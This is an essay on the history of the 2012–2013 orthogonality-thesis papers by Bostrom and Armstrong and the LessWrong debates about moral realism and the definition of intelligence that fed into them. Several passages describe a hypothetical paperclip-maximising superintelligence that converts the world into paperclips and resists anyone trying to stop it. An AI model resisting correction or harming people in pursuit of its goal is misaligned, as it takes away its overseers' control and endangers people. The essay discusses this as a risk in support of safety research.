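# How forum disputes over moral realism shaped the 2012–2013 papers on the orthogonality thesis

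## The thesis, the two papers and the forum threads behind them

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that an agent's intelligence and goals can vary independently. If so, people can infer almost nothing about a machine's goals from knowing that it is very capable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version in *General purpose intelligence* (2013). Both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University that Bostrom directed.

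Armstrong and Bostrom were both answering an argument that Armstrong kept running into. People told him that a sufficiently intelligent machine will work out what is right and do it, so nobody needs to worry much about the goals its builders gave it. In *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, Armstrong (2012) quoted the usual question, "why won't it figure out the right thing to do anyway?", and complained that people tend to stop thinking once they have asked it. Bostrom warned against assuming that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, would share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence or humility. He wrote that it is no less possible, and probably easier, to build one that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi.

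Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that, with a few exceptions that he lists, "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to a final one. Bostrom's human example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return, which many people do to stay out of trouble. His examples of final goals look pointless, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible.

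A user called thomblake laid out the everyday argument in full on LessWrong, the internet forum where Armstrong was collecting arguments, in a comment under Armstrong (2012), *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence*. thomblake presented it as what moral realists commonly think. On this view, morality is just what one ought to do, so anyone who is right about morality and free of weakness of will does the moral thing. A superintelligence will be better than humans at knowing facts, including moral facts, and may also be better at resisting weakness of will. It will therefore behave more morally than humans do and eventually arrive at the true morality.

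The argument needs moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, because otherwise there is no such truth for the machine to discover. It also relies on motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Without some such link, the machine could discover the moral truth and carry on as before. The usual objection to that link is the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, the view that beliefs never move an agent to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could hold every true moral belief and go on counting sand because that is what it wants.

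A person can consistently be a moral realist and accept the orthogonality thesis, because realism by itself claims only that moral truths exist. The two views conflict if one also assumes that high intelligence is enough to find those truths and that finding them is enough to make an agent act on them. Bostrom also argued that the thesis could hold even if the Humean theory of motivation is false.

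### What forum readers already believed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of superintelligent machines, founded LessWrong in 2009. His older essays were common reading there, and in 2012 members were reposting them in order, one at a time, for fresh discussion. His essay closest to this dispute is *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). He begins by asking why anyone would find it terrifying that some possible minds might never agree with us, even in principle. He observes that some people are untroubled because they treat all such claims as personal opinion anyway. Others cannot accept the idea because they feel that a truth some mind could forever reject would not be much of a truth.

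The core of his answer is in a two-sentence summary that MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] No Universally Compelling Arguments*, attached to the repost. A mind is a physical process that takes an argument as input, and agreeing is one of the things it might do next. For any argument, somebody could specify a mind that does something else, so no argument persuades every possible mind.

A realist can accept every step of this argument. In a later forum exchange, one reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's reasoning applies to mathematics and science as much as to morality, and asked why it should threaten the objectivity of morality but not that of mathematics. The point seems right as far as it goes. People don't consider a proof weaker just because some conceivable mind would refuse to follow it, and a realist may add that a moral argument only has to move rational agents, not every possible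 mind.

Yudkowsky's reasoning in the 2008 post shows that a mind could be unmoved by any moral argument, but it does not by itself show that such a mind could also plan and predict better than any human. A realist will suspect that the same defect that makes the mind unresponsive to moral reasons will make it stupid in other ways. The orthogonality thesis denies this. Armstrong does not cite the post, and the only text by Yudkowsky in his reference list is an AI design document from 2001.

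### The order of the documents

Bostrom's manuscript was older than the 2012 threads. Armstrong's bibliography dates it to 2011, as does *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis* (2013) by Jonatas Müller, a critic of the thesis. When Armstrong opened his request for arguments in April 2012, he told readers that Bostrom's paper had already been accepted. That same month, before the paper appeared in the journal's May issue, the academic John Danaher discussed it as a recent article in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), a post on his philosophy blog, Philosophical Disquisitions.

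Armstrong, by contrast, worked in public from an early stage. He asked the forum for its strongest arguments for or against the thesis and promised karma (the forum's votes of approval) and acknowledgements in return. By 30 April he was referring in comments to "my paper". He then shared a complete draft of *General purpose intelligence* (2012), with an abstract and bibliography, and invited comments of any kind, "including stylistic ones". The draft's exact date is uncertain, but its bibliography lists a web page he retrieved in May 2012, and a forum comment of 1 June links to it.

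The next comparable posts appeared in March 2013, three of them within nine days. Müller published his objections on the 10th. Someone, probably Diego Caleiro, proposed an amendment to Armstrong's argument on the 13th. Armstrong added Caleiro's name to his acknowledgements between the draft and the final text. On the 18th, Armstrong posted the accepted version, due in the December edition of the journal *Analysis and Metaphysics*, with a footnote that points to the amendment post.

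| Date | Document | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2008 | *No Universally Compelling Arguments* | Blog post by Yudkowsky |
| By April 2012 | Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will* | Accepted manuscript |
| 3 April 2012 | Philosophical Disquisitions | Danaher's blog post on Bostrom's article |
| April 2012 | *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* (the April thread) | Armstrong's request for arguments; 293 comments |
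| 30 April 2012 | Armstrong, *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* | Short forum post |
| May 2012 | Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will* | *Minds and Machines*, volume 22, issue 2 |
| May 2012, or 1 June at the latest | *General purpose intelligence* (the draft) | Full paper posted for comment |
| 10 March 2013 | *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis* | Forum post by Müller |
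| 13 March 2013 | Proposal for amending Armstrong's paper | Forum post, probably by Caleiro |
| 18 March 2013 | Armstrong, *General purpose intelligence* (the final text) | Accepted version, posted on LessWrong |
| 2013 | Armstrong (2013), *General purpose intelligence* | *Analysis and Metaphysics* 12, pp. 68–84 |

These dates make it unlikely that the 2012 threads influenced Bostrom's paper. He could in principle have changed a sentence between acceptance and print, but there is no sign that he did so because of the forum. Bostrom thanks nine people by name and three anonymous referees, and credits no thread. He was nevertheless familiar with some of the forum's ideas. He quotes Yudkowsky at some length on the monsters of pulp magazine covers, who carry off human women as though any creature would find them attractive, and Armstrong is one of the nine people he thanks. Arguments from that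 circle could have reached him through books or conversation, but this would have happened before April 2012 and left no trace that a reader can now follow.

The evidence is much better for Armstrong, because anyone can compare his draft with the final text. Some changes can be traced directly to a comment. In the draft, he imagined taking a devoted charity worker's goals and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips". A commenter warned that readers from outside LessWrong might not understand the phrase and suggested "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe", which is the wording in the final text.

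Other changes can't be traced to a source in this way. The draft has "interim goals" and "terminal goals" where the final text uses Bostrom's terms, "instrumental goals" and "final goals". A forum reader or a referee may have asked for that change, or Armstrong may have matched his vocabulary to Bostrom's paper, which had come out by then. In the abstract he had called his version of the thesis "slightly narrower" than Bostrom's, and by March 2013 he had dropped the word "slightly". That fits the many hedges he added elsewhere, but there is no indication here of who persuaded him to add them.

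The final acknowledgements list six names that the draft's lack, but Armstrong doesn't link any of them to a particular change. Some of the criticism was also private. When a commenter found a technical error in the draft, Armstrong replied that Daniel, evidently the Daniel Dewey whom he thanks, had reviewed the paper without raising the point. Attributions are therefore safest when a commenter objects, Armstrong promises a revision in reply, and the revision then appears. A resemblance between an objection and a later change is weaker evidence, because several people could have made the same objection in private.

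The accepted text of *General Purpose Intelligence* from March 2013, which Armstrong posted, is probably a fair guide to the printed article. An editor might have altered it before printing, but the publisher's abstract differs from the one Armstrong posted only in an American spelling and the placement of a comma.

### What Armstrong wanted the paper to do

In the April thread, Armstrong said his work would complement Bostrom's paper, which showed that the thesis is compatible with many philosophical positions that seem to contradict it. Armstrong wanted to add the positive case, so that when the everyday argument came up again, people could cite a published answer instead of starting over. He jokingly asked contributors to imagine persuading "a conservative philosopher who's caught a bad case of moral realism".

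In the comments on Armstrong's post of 30 April, the forum member Wei Dai questioned whether anyone held the opposing view. He observed that Bostrom claimed only theoretical possibility, and had said in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard in practice. "But then who are they arguing against?" he asked. He wondered whether any AI researcher thought that a builder with unlimited computing power and intelligence would still be unable to create machines with diverse goals. Armstrong indicated his targets in replies to another user in the same discussion. He said the argument was useful for "hitting certain philosophers with", in particular moral realists who doubted that AI could become very powerful. He also said he knew quite a few people who believed both that a superintelligence would converge on the true morality and that its makers could control it, but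 he declined to name them.

In the note at the head of the draft, Armstrong says that the paper is meant mainly for philosophers, not AI programmers, and that it will succeed if it forces people who expect intelligent machines to be moral to argue for that view instead of treating it as the default. This is a modest claim about the burden of proof. Armstrong had to show only that someone who expects a superintelligence to find morality compelling must give a reason, not that no superintelligence ever would. Much of the paper therefore lists what a person must believe in order to deny the thesis.

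A commenter doubted that the paper was worth the trouble. He expected the typical AI researcher to agree that machines with arbitrary goals are possible if somebody tries to build them, but to add that the researcher's own approach will probably produce a benevolent one. Armstrong answered that the paper was a "first step", aimed more at philosophers, and that the practical arguments for researchers would come later, with this paper as background. He conceded that he might have spent too much time around philosophers, and that this paper was also much easier to write first and good practice. The commenter still worried that people would cite it to AI researchers, who would think they were being attacked for a view they did not hold. Armstrong said he would try to add a disclaimer.

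Another reader asked him to write a hostile referee's report on his own paper, as his opponents would. Armstrong replied that he could not. He said he had read the relevant papers and debated philosophers in person, and could counter their arguments but not change their opinions. Behind those opinions he kept finding an unstated moral realism that made less sense to him the more he analysed it. He said he could argue for theism if he had to, but not for this position, and he asked for help. His candid admission is a reason for caution about the paper, since an author who cannot argue the opposing case as its supporters would may well miss its best version.

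By March 2013 Armstrong had found opponents to cite. In the final text he concedes that someone who rejects moral realism might think the thesis too obvious to need defending, but answers that the contrary view is surprisingly common. András Kornai had used that view as a starting point for work on AI morality, drawing on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that every agent must respect all other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Mark Waser had argued that certain moralities attract any AI that starts out under mild constraints. Armstrong also cites Danaher's post as an example of direct criticism of the thesis. Gewirth's book offers the kind of positive argument that Armstrong had demanded in the draft, but he gives it one sentence and does not examine its premises.

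## Intelligence, rationality and efficiency: narrowing the key word

Much of the dispute over the orthogonality thesis comes from what people mean by "intelligent". Many use the word for someone who responds to good reasons and gives up a bad aim as readily as a bad plan. Moral realists count moral reasons among the good ones. On that usage, an immoral superintelligence is close to a contradiction, because it would be ignoring important reasons. The contradiction disappears if "intelligent" only means skilled at reaching one's goals, because someone can be skilled at reaching immoral goals, such as poisoning people.

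Vladimir Slepnev, who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it, had met the first usage several times in conversation. He described the typical exchange in a comment on *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, Armstrong's April thread. His opponent, whom he calls "Victim", expects a smart machine to tell right from wrong, since humans can. Slepnev asks him to forget the word "intelligence" and imagine a machine that examines every possible action and mechanically picks the one that leads to the most paperclips. With enough computing power and knowledge, it might convert the whole world into a paperclip factory. It would also resist anyone who tried to stop it, because nothing in its goal concerns humans.

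The opponent objects that such a machine would not be "truly intelligent". Slepnev replies that the definition doesn't matter if humanity can someday build the machine. The opponent agrees that it could be very dangerous because it is "super-efficient", but still won't call it intelligent. Slepnev mutters that "super-efficient" is what he means by "superintelligent".

The opponent still believes that true intelligence brings moral insight, and has accepted only that something else could be just as dangerous. That was enough for Slepnev's purpose. Another reader, satt, wanted to attack the first premise instead, arguing that humans can't reliably tell right from wrong either. Slepnev answered that this would not explain why a superintelligence might not share human morals.

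Other readers wanted to drop the word. One proposed "outcome pump", and Paul Crowley suggested "a really powerful optimization process". The user Manfred preferred to describe what happens to a computer when somebody upgrades its hardware, or to a chess program when it stops checking every move and starts using good rules of thumb. An advantage of this description is that few people expect a hardware upgrade to make a computer more moral.

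### Bostrom's definition and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Bostrom defines "intelligence" before he states the thesis. He takes it to be roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, and later describes it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which an agent can use for any goal. He specifies that the thesis is about how motivation relates to intelligence, not to rationality or reason. Some philosophers build standards into the word "rationality" that he wants to leave out.

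His example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man with future-Tuesday indifference. This man cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, and equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. He minds pain as much as anyone does once a Tuesday arrives, but he doesn't mind the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He therefore always prefers great suffering on a coming Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit stipulates that this indifference is a bare fact about him.

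Suppose the man needs a tooth pulled, and the dentist has anaesthetic on every day but Tuesday. He books Tuesday. His planning may be flawless. He has predicted the pain correctly, and he has paid in advance because he knows he will want to back out on the day. If intelligence includes responding to good reasons, he falls short, since the name of a day hardly seems a reason to disregard agony. But he may still be as intelligent as anybody if intelligence means instrumental rationality. Slepnev's machine could have the same quirk without losing power, because its builder would only have to make it count pain on future Tuesdays as zero. Bostrom needs the reader to grant only that the man is not necessarily unintelligent, and he takes no position on whether Parfit is right to call the man irrational.

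The case is a little less simple than Bostrom suggests, because the man's preferences on Monday conflict with his preferences on Tuesday, and somebody could exploit this. Suppose he expects a mild pain on Wednesday. On Monday he would pay a small sum to exchange it for agony on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, when he cares about that day's pain again, he would pay a much larger sum to change back. He would then have the Wednesday pain he started with, and less money. A good planner would foresee this and refuse the first trade, or accept it only after making the second impossible. The indifference is therefore compatible with excellent planning, but some of that planning has to protect the man from his own later choices. A paperclip maximiser doesn't have this problem, because its goal stays the same every day.

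Bostrom moves from the example to morality. He writes that an agent could have impeccable instrumental rationality and still lack some other faculty that full rationality requires. Parfit's man shows that being good at planning and having sensible preferences are different ideas. But Parfit invented him and assigned him both his planning ability and his preferences, so the example, like Yudkowsky's unpersuadable minds, doesn't show that such a mind could also out-plan any human.

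Bostrom chooses the narrow meaning for a practical reason. He wants to work out what different kinds of systems would do, and for that their skill at reaching goals matters most. He grants that it can be important to ask whether a machine's behaviour is prudent or morally justifiable, but he worries that these questions might distract people from systems that fail such standards and are still very powerful.

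### Armstrong's "efficient agent"

Armstrong thought even "intelligence" had too many connotations. In the draft of *General purpose intelligence*, he says a better term would be "efficiency", or instrumental rationality, or the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources, citing the AI researcher Pei Wang for the last phrase. He keeps words such as "superintelligence" because they are well established, but uses them as synonyms for "efficient agent" and "superefficient algorithm". His test is whether an agent can effectively achieve its goals in general situations, not whether its internal process fits anybody's definition of intelligence.

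He then defines levels of ability by performance. A human-level AI can do any task at least as well as an average human, though he allows this to be limited to tasks that can be done over the internet. His examples include composing ironic limericks and debating the proper role of religion in politics. A superhuman AI would exceed the best human at all or almost all tasks. For tasks with no clear scale, such as making art, most people would have to agree that the AI's work is among the very best.

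Armstrong may have taken the term from Slepnev. The dialogue has "super-efficient", the draft that followed has "superefficient", and Armstrong thanks Slepnev in both versions of the paper. But Armstrong never links the word to the dialogue, and "efficient" is common enough that he could easily have arrived at it alone or while reading Wang.

In the comments on the draft, Armstrong said he would "hammer the point" that efficiency is not rationality. He had chosen "efficiency" partly to avoid provoking moral realists. The final text of *General purpose intelligence* shows a few signs of this effort. "Efficiency" is among the keywords, and an agent that wanted to be "an idiot" in the draft now wants to be "much less efficient". *General purpose intelligence* also adds a warning to AI designers that high intelligence and efficiency are not enough to guarantee good goals.

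Armstrong does not press the distinction hard, though. He never explicitly states that efficiency is not rationality, and he still gives "instrumental rationality" as another name for efficiency. He also uses "rational" in two senses. When he discusses utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much an agent values it, a "rational agent" is one that maximises its function, whatever that function is. Later he considers the claim that all "rational beings" designed by humans would follow the same morality, where the word carries all the connotations he wanted to avoid.

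He uses that second claim to show how much depends on wording. He writes that it sounds plausible, but that it seems ridiculous to claim that all superefficient algorithms designed by humans would accomplish the same task. The comparison is not quite fair, because he changes both "rational beings" to algorithms and "morality" to a task. People can share a morality and still do very different things with their lives. A commenter on the draft made this point with the example of a man who wants to be an athlete and another who wants to be a writer, neither of whom is immoral for it.

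The opening added in the final text has a related weakness. Armstrong begins with scientists and mathematicians as the stereotype of highly intelligent people, and notes that their politics and ethics have been "all over the map". Oppenheimer was on the left and von Neumann on the right; Darwin was humanitarian and Newton vindictive. In the April thread, a reader had already suggested pointing to figures such as Napoleon and Newton, and Armstrong replied that he was planning to. Will Newsome objected in the same thread that the argument depended on "that slippery word", intelligence. He wrote that if the word means influence on the world, one could argue that Jesus was the most intelligent person ever, and one could also argue that Archimedes wasn't very intelligent, since he barely knew any calculus.

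Newsome had a point, and it applies to the published opening too. The people on Armstrong's list were very good at science or mathematics, but he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in general situations, and proving a great theorem is weak evidence of that ability. His examples show that brilliant people can be unkind, which hardly anyone disputes, but they rely on the everyday meaning of "intelligence", which he asks readers to set aside a few paragraphs later.

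### What the narrower meaning leaves standing

A paperclip maximiser that can out-plan all of humanity is dangerous whether or not it counts as truly intelligent, so the warning about such machines does not depend on the word. But the narrower claim gives no reason to doubt that a fully rational agent would be moral, and a realist can accept everything Bostrom says about intelligence while still believing that it would.

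In the April thread, a user called TheAncientGeek wrote that "crazy people", and people below a certain level of intelligence, cannot discover objective moral truth. If a machine with fixed goals and purely instrumental rationality could not discover it either, he saw that as a failing of the machine. He would classify the paperclip maximiser as a "crazy person" rather than a "rational agent", though this would not make the machine any safer.

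TheAncientGeek also thought that the narrowing had a drawback. He asked Slepnev why anyone concerned about unintelligent but super-efficient machines would take that concern to AI researchers, who are generally not trying to build them. Armstrong's definitions suggest an answer, since a researcher who wants a machine that does research or runs companies better than any human is trying to build something efficient in Armstrong's sense, whatever else it may be. TheAncientGeek could still reply that the methods these researchers actually use will produce more than bare efficiency, but he would have to argue for that engineering claim separately.

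Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online explanation of the idea, holds that the thesis is meant to be true in practice and not by definition, though defining intelligence as skill at reaching whatever goal an agent has might seem to make it trivial. It says that it would count against the thesis if agents turned out to have special difficulty working out how to keep pursuing their goal, or what kind of successor would share it, whenever that goal was something other than being nice to all sapient life. High skill would then fit some goals better than others, even under the narrow definition.

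So a realist can attack the narrowed thesis too, by arguing that great skill brings moral understanding with it. The forum post *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, whose author puts the odds of moral realism at about 85%, addresses the objection to the realist's case that a superintelligence would "just gain instrumental rationality".

Armstrong's definition of a superhuman AI helps the moral realist. Such a machine would beat the best humans at almost every task, and writing moral philosophy is a task. Bostrom can suppose that an agent lacks the faculty for grasping moral facts, but this is harder to believe of a machine that argues about ethics better than any philosopher. It might produce excellent arguments without understanding their subject, or ethics might be one of the few tasks at which it doesn't beat humans. Otherwise it knows the moral truth, if there is one, and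 a defender of the orthogonality thesis has to explain why that knowledge wouldn't change its goals.

### Could an agent value rationality for itself?

Bostrom and Armstrong both treat reasoning as a tool. In the discussion under the draft, one commenter described rationality as what you do in pursuit of something more important to you, not an end goal. He was answering the suggestion that a sufficiently reflective agent would avoid having arbitrary goals. He argued that avoiding arbitrary beliefs helps an agent get what it wants, but avoiding arbitrary goals does not help it achieve the goal it already has.

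His opponent was almost certainly TheAncientGeek, who used the same phrase for single-minded machines, "Artificial Obsessive Compulsives", in the April thread. He rejected the view that rationality can only be a means to an end. He argued that an agent could value it for itself, and would then avoid arbitrary goals whether or not this helped with its other aims. He found it particularly odd that believers in orthogonality overlooked this possibility, because their own thesis implies that almost anything can be a final goal, including being rational.

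The commenter conceded that such agents are possible. He expected that an agent that cared about the properties of its goals, and could modify them, would probably settle into some self-consistent arrangement. But different agents could care about different properties and settle into different arrangements, and many possible agents would not care about such properties at all. TheAncientGeek then proposed that if agents that don't value rationality are dangerous, people should build ones that do, just as carmakers fit brakes because cars without them are dangerous. A commenter asked what an agent that valued rationality would do and how anyone would build it. TheAncientGeek said it would do the kind of thing that Yudkowsky and other promoters of rationality urge people to do. He said he could explain how to build it only in the same very broad terms that others used to explain how to build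 the obsessive kind.

TheAncientGeek was right that the thesis allows rationality to be a final goal. But an agent with that goal is an example of orthogonality. To refute the thesis, he would have to show that every highly capable agent must value rationality for its own sake, and his comparison with brakes assumes the opposite, because a car can be built without brakes. His objection does undermine the habit of treating instrumental rationality as the only kind. In the same discussion, Armstrong complained that realists reach their conclusion by playing around with the meaning of "rationality". A commenter, probably TheAncientGeek again, replied that it was the purely instrumental meaning that departed from tradition. The commenter wrote that since at least Plato, people have thought that learning to be rational improves a person and changes their values.

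Probably none of this influenced either paper. TheAncientGeek's comments mention MIRI, the name the Singularity Institute adopted in 2013, so he wrote them long after the draft appeared and perhaps after Armstrong had finished the final text.

### Whether "goals" are the right place to start

Another objection to the draft, probably from Will Newsome, concerned the word "goal". Newsome asked whether his opponents were sure that they were right to describe agents in terms of goals instead of morality. He suggested that they might be "smuggling in conclusions" that make it seem unlikely that all agents would converge. Many philosophers who study the nature of ethics would start from rational morality and might reach a different answer.

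The commenter Newsome was addressing said that he did not consider goals a basic part of reality. He was only reasoning about what a physical system would do if somebody designed it to pursue a goal. He didn't deny that people could build agents on some other basis, including Newsome's "rational morality", though he did not know what that was. He asked whether Newsome was claiming that a goal-driven agent is impossible. Newsome answered that, on a rich enough concept of "agent", it might be. He said that systems that only make local improvements, a little like a body regulating its temperature, might not count as agents because they don't make complex decisions guided by norms, "or something like that".

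This is close to what Slepnev's opponent said about intelligence, except that the disputed word is now "agent". Slepnev's answer works here too, because a system that doesn't count as an agent under some richer concept could still turn the world into paperclips. Armstrong's own notion of a goal is broad enough to cover such a system, and even a thermostat. In a footnote he says that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so if it ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is among its goals.

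In the final text, Armstrong added that he speaks of final goals to avoid the "implicit anthropomorphisation" in terms such as "ethics". Newsome may have influenced this addition, but no evidence links him to it, and Armstrong had already thanked him in the draft, before this exchange. The explanation doesn't answer the objection, because a realist who thinks that morality binds every rational being will deny that "ethics" is a specifically human notion.

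The goal-based picture also fits humans awkwardly, and they are the only highly intelligent agents we know of. A commenter on the draft argued that humans don't really have goals, if a goal is a definite ranking of possible outcomes that a person acts on. He said they have tendencies, and values that they express in unclear language. He wondered whether evolution nearly always produces such agents, which could acquire real goals only by doing philosophy. If so, their reasoning would help determine their goals, and we couldn't describe the goals first and then ask how efficiently the agents pursue them. His opponent replied that humans do have real goals beneath their confusion, such as continuing to live in ways they enjoy, and that philosophy helps clarify them. He also insisted that an agent that already had a goal in the strict sense would not abandon it because of a philosophical argument.

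## Whether moral knowledge must motivate: Bostrom's replies and Danaher's criticism

A moral realist can accept the narrow meaning of "intelligence" and still argue that a superintelligence would behave morally. The argument has four premises:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would know them.
3. Knowing a moral truth gives an agent some motivation to act on it.
4. That motivation would be strong enough to govern what the agent does.

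If all four are true, a superintelligence cannot have just any final goal. A machine that began by wanting only paperclips would learn that turning people into paperclips is wrong and would stop.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook, but the argument needs it because motivational internalism guarantees only some motivation. People often know what they should do, feel some motivation to do it, and still do something else. The premises also have to hold for every possible highly intelligent agent, because Bostrom claims only that most combinations of intelligence and final goal are logically possible. A realist who shows that superintelligences would usually be moral has not contradicted him.

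John Danaher presented a version of the argument, which he calls the motivating-belief objection, in an April 2012 post on Philosophical Disquisitions. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs will be, including its moral beliefs, and accurate moral beliefs motivate. More intelligent agents are therefore more likely to act on accurate moral beliefs. Since those beliefs forbid some goals, permit others and require others, the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is that certain final goals are ruled out for it. The weakness of this argument is that its conclusion is only probabilistic. It allows for an occasional superintelligence that wants paperclips, and Bostrom's thesis requires only that possibility.

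The four premises depend on the assumption that the moral truth forbids at least some things, and Danaher states this assumption. He thinks it unlikely, but possible, that accurate moral beliefs would permit everything.

Bostrom does not address whether moral truths exist, which let him write for readers on both sides of the question. Forum readers did debate it. In *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, the user Desrtopa suggested asking realists how the observable universe would differ if there were no fundamental moral values. Desrtopa thought that if nobody could name a difference, such values were like an invisible dragon. TheAncientGeek asked in return whether the universe would look any different without mathematical truths. Desrtopa said it probably would, since adding the same numbers might then give different sums on different occasions. Desrtopa also argued that people have abundant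 evidence that mathematical reasoning works, but nothing comparable for moral reasoning. The two continued the discussion but never agreed.

### Hume on motivation and Hume on "is" and "ought"

The Humean theory of motivation contradicts the third premise, because on that theory no belief moves an agent without a desire. Bostrom says the theory would support the orthogonality thesis by undercutting one possible objection, but he writes that the thesis "does not presuppose it". He does not argue for the theory himself, and instead cites defences by Michael Smith, David Lewis and Neil Sinhababu in a footnote. Danaher considers the link between moral belief and motivation the obvious flaw in the realist's argument, but he also declines to go into the literature.

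The Humean theory alone would not prove the orthogonality thesis. A Humean could believe that great intelligence always happens to come with a desire to do what is right. Moral beliefs would then motivate every superintelligence by combining with that desire. Ruling this out requires the further claim that an agent's desires can vary freely however intelligent it is, which is very nearly the orthogonality thesis itself.

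One reader of the April thread, roystgnr, asked how the thesis differs from "Hume's Guillotine", Hume's claim that nobody can derive a conclusion about what ought to be from premises that are only about what is. roystgnr suggested that if Armstrong wanted published arguments, he could start with Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* and work forward. roystgnr had not yet read Bostrom's paper. Another user, timtyler, replied that it cites Hume, and Armstrong added that Bostrom spends most of it arguing that Hume isn't needed.

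Armstrong was exaggerating. Bostrom discusses Hume in only two paragraphs of a sixteen-page paper, about half of which concerns instrumental goals, and his reference list contains nothing by Hume. Armstrong also answered a slightly different question from the one roystgnr had asked, because Bostrom's two paragraphs are about motivation, while the gap between "is" and "ought" is about inference.

The orthogonality thesis and Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" could each hold without the other. If a philosopher derived "you ought not to kill" from facts about suffering, Hume would be wrong about the gap, but the thesis could still be true because a machine might follow every step of the proof and still kill. If no such derivation exists, but every intelligent being directly perceives moral truths and finds them irresistible, then Hume would be right about the gap and the thesis would be false.

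Arbital explains the connection that remains. A paperclip maximiser needs to know things like how many paperclips a plan would produce and which plan would produce the most. These are questions about what is, and the machine can answer them as well as anyone without considering what ought to be. So when it takes a person apart for raw material, it isn't disagreeing with that person about the value of human life. This holds whether or not anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is", as long as people can separate the factual questions and answer them without settling any moral ones.

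Armstrong came closer to answering roystgnr in his own paper. The final text of *General purpose intelligence* describes the thesis as analogous to Hume's but applied more narrowly. In the draft, Armstrong wrote only that, according to Bostrom, the thesis does not depend on the Humean theory. In the final text he added that it could still be true under other philosophical theories. This describes Bostrom's argument more accurately, although nothing connects the change to roystgnr's question.

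### Desires strong enough to win

Bostrom next supposes that Hume was wrong and that some beliefs do motivate on their own. He writes that the thesis could still be true if an agent, "be it ever so intelligent", can have standing desires of "sufficient, overriding strength". This replies to the fourth premise. The machine knows that it is doing wrong and has some motivation to stop, but its desire for paperclips is a thousand times stronger.

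Danaher expected moral beliefs, if they motivate at all, to motivate very strongly, because a moral belief gives its holder a decisive reason to do something or refrain from it. But a decisive reason need not produce a strong motive. A smoker may believe he has a decisive reason to quit and still light another cigarette. The realist can answer that this is weakness of will, which a superintelligence would be better at resisting. Willpower, though, helps an agent stick to what it most wants, so a machine that most wants paperclips would use its willpower to resist the moral motive.

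To defeat Bostrom's reply, a realist has to hold that moral belief would outweigh even the strongest desire a builder could install. This is a much stronger claim than internalism. When Danaher returned to the subject in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he expected only the "staunch moral realist" to make it.

A LessWrong reading group discussed the book later that year, and its organiser quoted Danaher's new post at length in *Superintelligence 9*. Danaher had written that Bostrom "wisely" avoided depending on Hume. One commenter had "the opposite reaction", writing that the Humean theory is correct and that Bostrom's efforts to avoid depending on it seemed like "splitting hairs". The commenter argued that people can measure a motive's strength only against other motives, so if some desires could overwhelm moral beliefs, those beliefs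 motivate only weakly. The Humean theory would then be false, but so close to the truth that the error wouldn't matter.

The commenter was right about how we measure motives, but having a faint moral motive still differs slightly from having none. If two plans would produce equally many paperclips and only one would kill people, a machine with a faint moral motive would choose the other plan, while a machine with no moral motive would be indifferent. If Bostrom is right about strong desires but Hume was wrong, every sufficiently knowledgeable agent might share one weak final goal. Bostrom's phrase "more or less any final goal" allows for this. Such a goal would give people little protection, since a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible would seldom face an exact tie.

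### Intelligence without moral knowledge

Another of Bostrom's replies, which follows his discussion of Parfit, is that high intelligence may not require an agent to acquire the beliefs that supposedly motivate, as the second premise claims. He grants for the sake of argument that there are objective moral facts, that any fully rational agent would comprehend them, and that anybody who fully comprehends them is necessarily motivated to act accordingly. The orthogonality thesis could still be true, he argues, because an agent with impeccable instrumental rationality might lack some faculty needed to comprehend those facts. He adds that an agent could even be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain.

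Danaher found this puzzling in 2012. Accurate beliefs seemed to him part of intelligence, even as Bostrom defined it, because an agent can't choose good means without knowing what the world is like. He is right that planning requires some accurate beliefs, but these may not include moral ones.

One objection discussed on Arbital is that arguments for orthogonality prove too much, because similar arguments would show that some minds think 2 + 2 = 5. A paperclip maximiser with that belief would keep ordering the wrong amount of wire, whereas one with no opinion on whether cruelty is wrong would still order the right amount. It would need to know what people consider cruel to predict when they would resist, but it could learn this fact about their psychology without any view on whether they are right. So a realist who compares moral truths to mathematical ones still has to explain what mistakes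 a planner would make by not knowing the moral ones.

In his doctoral thesis, Danaher had defended a form of constructivism, which builds moral facts out of the basic elements of practical or instrumental rationality. If this is correct, a superb instrumental reasoner already has everything it needs to work out morality, and it is hard to see how it could lack a separate moral faculty. But Danaher mentions the view only to explain his interest in Bostrom's article and does not defend it in the post. A constructivist could also use the four-premise argument without being a realist, because the argument requires only moral truths that a reasoner can reach.

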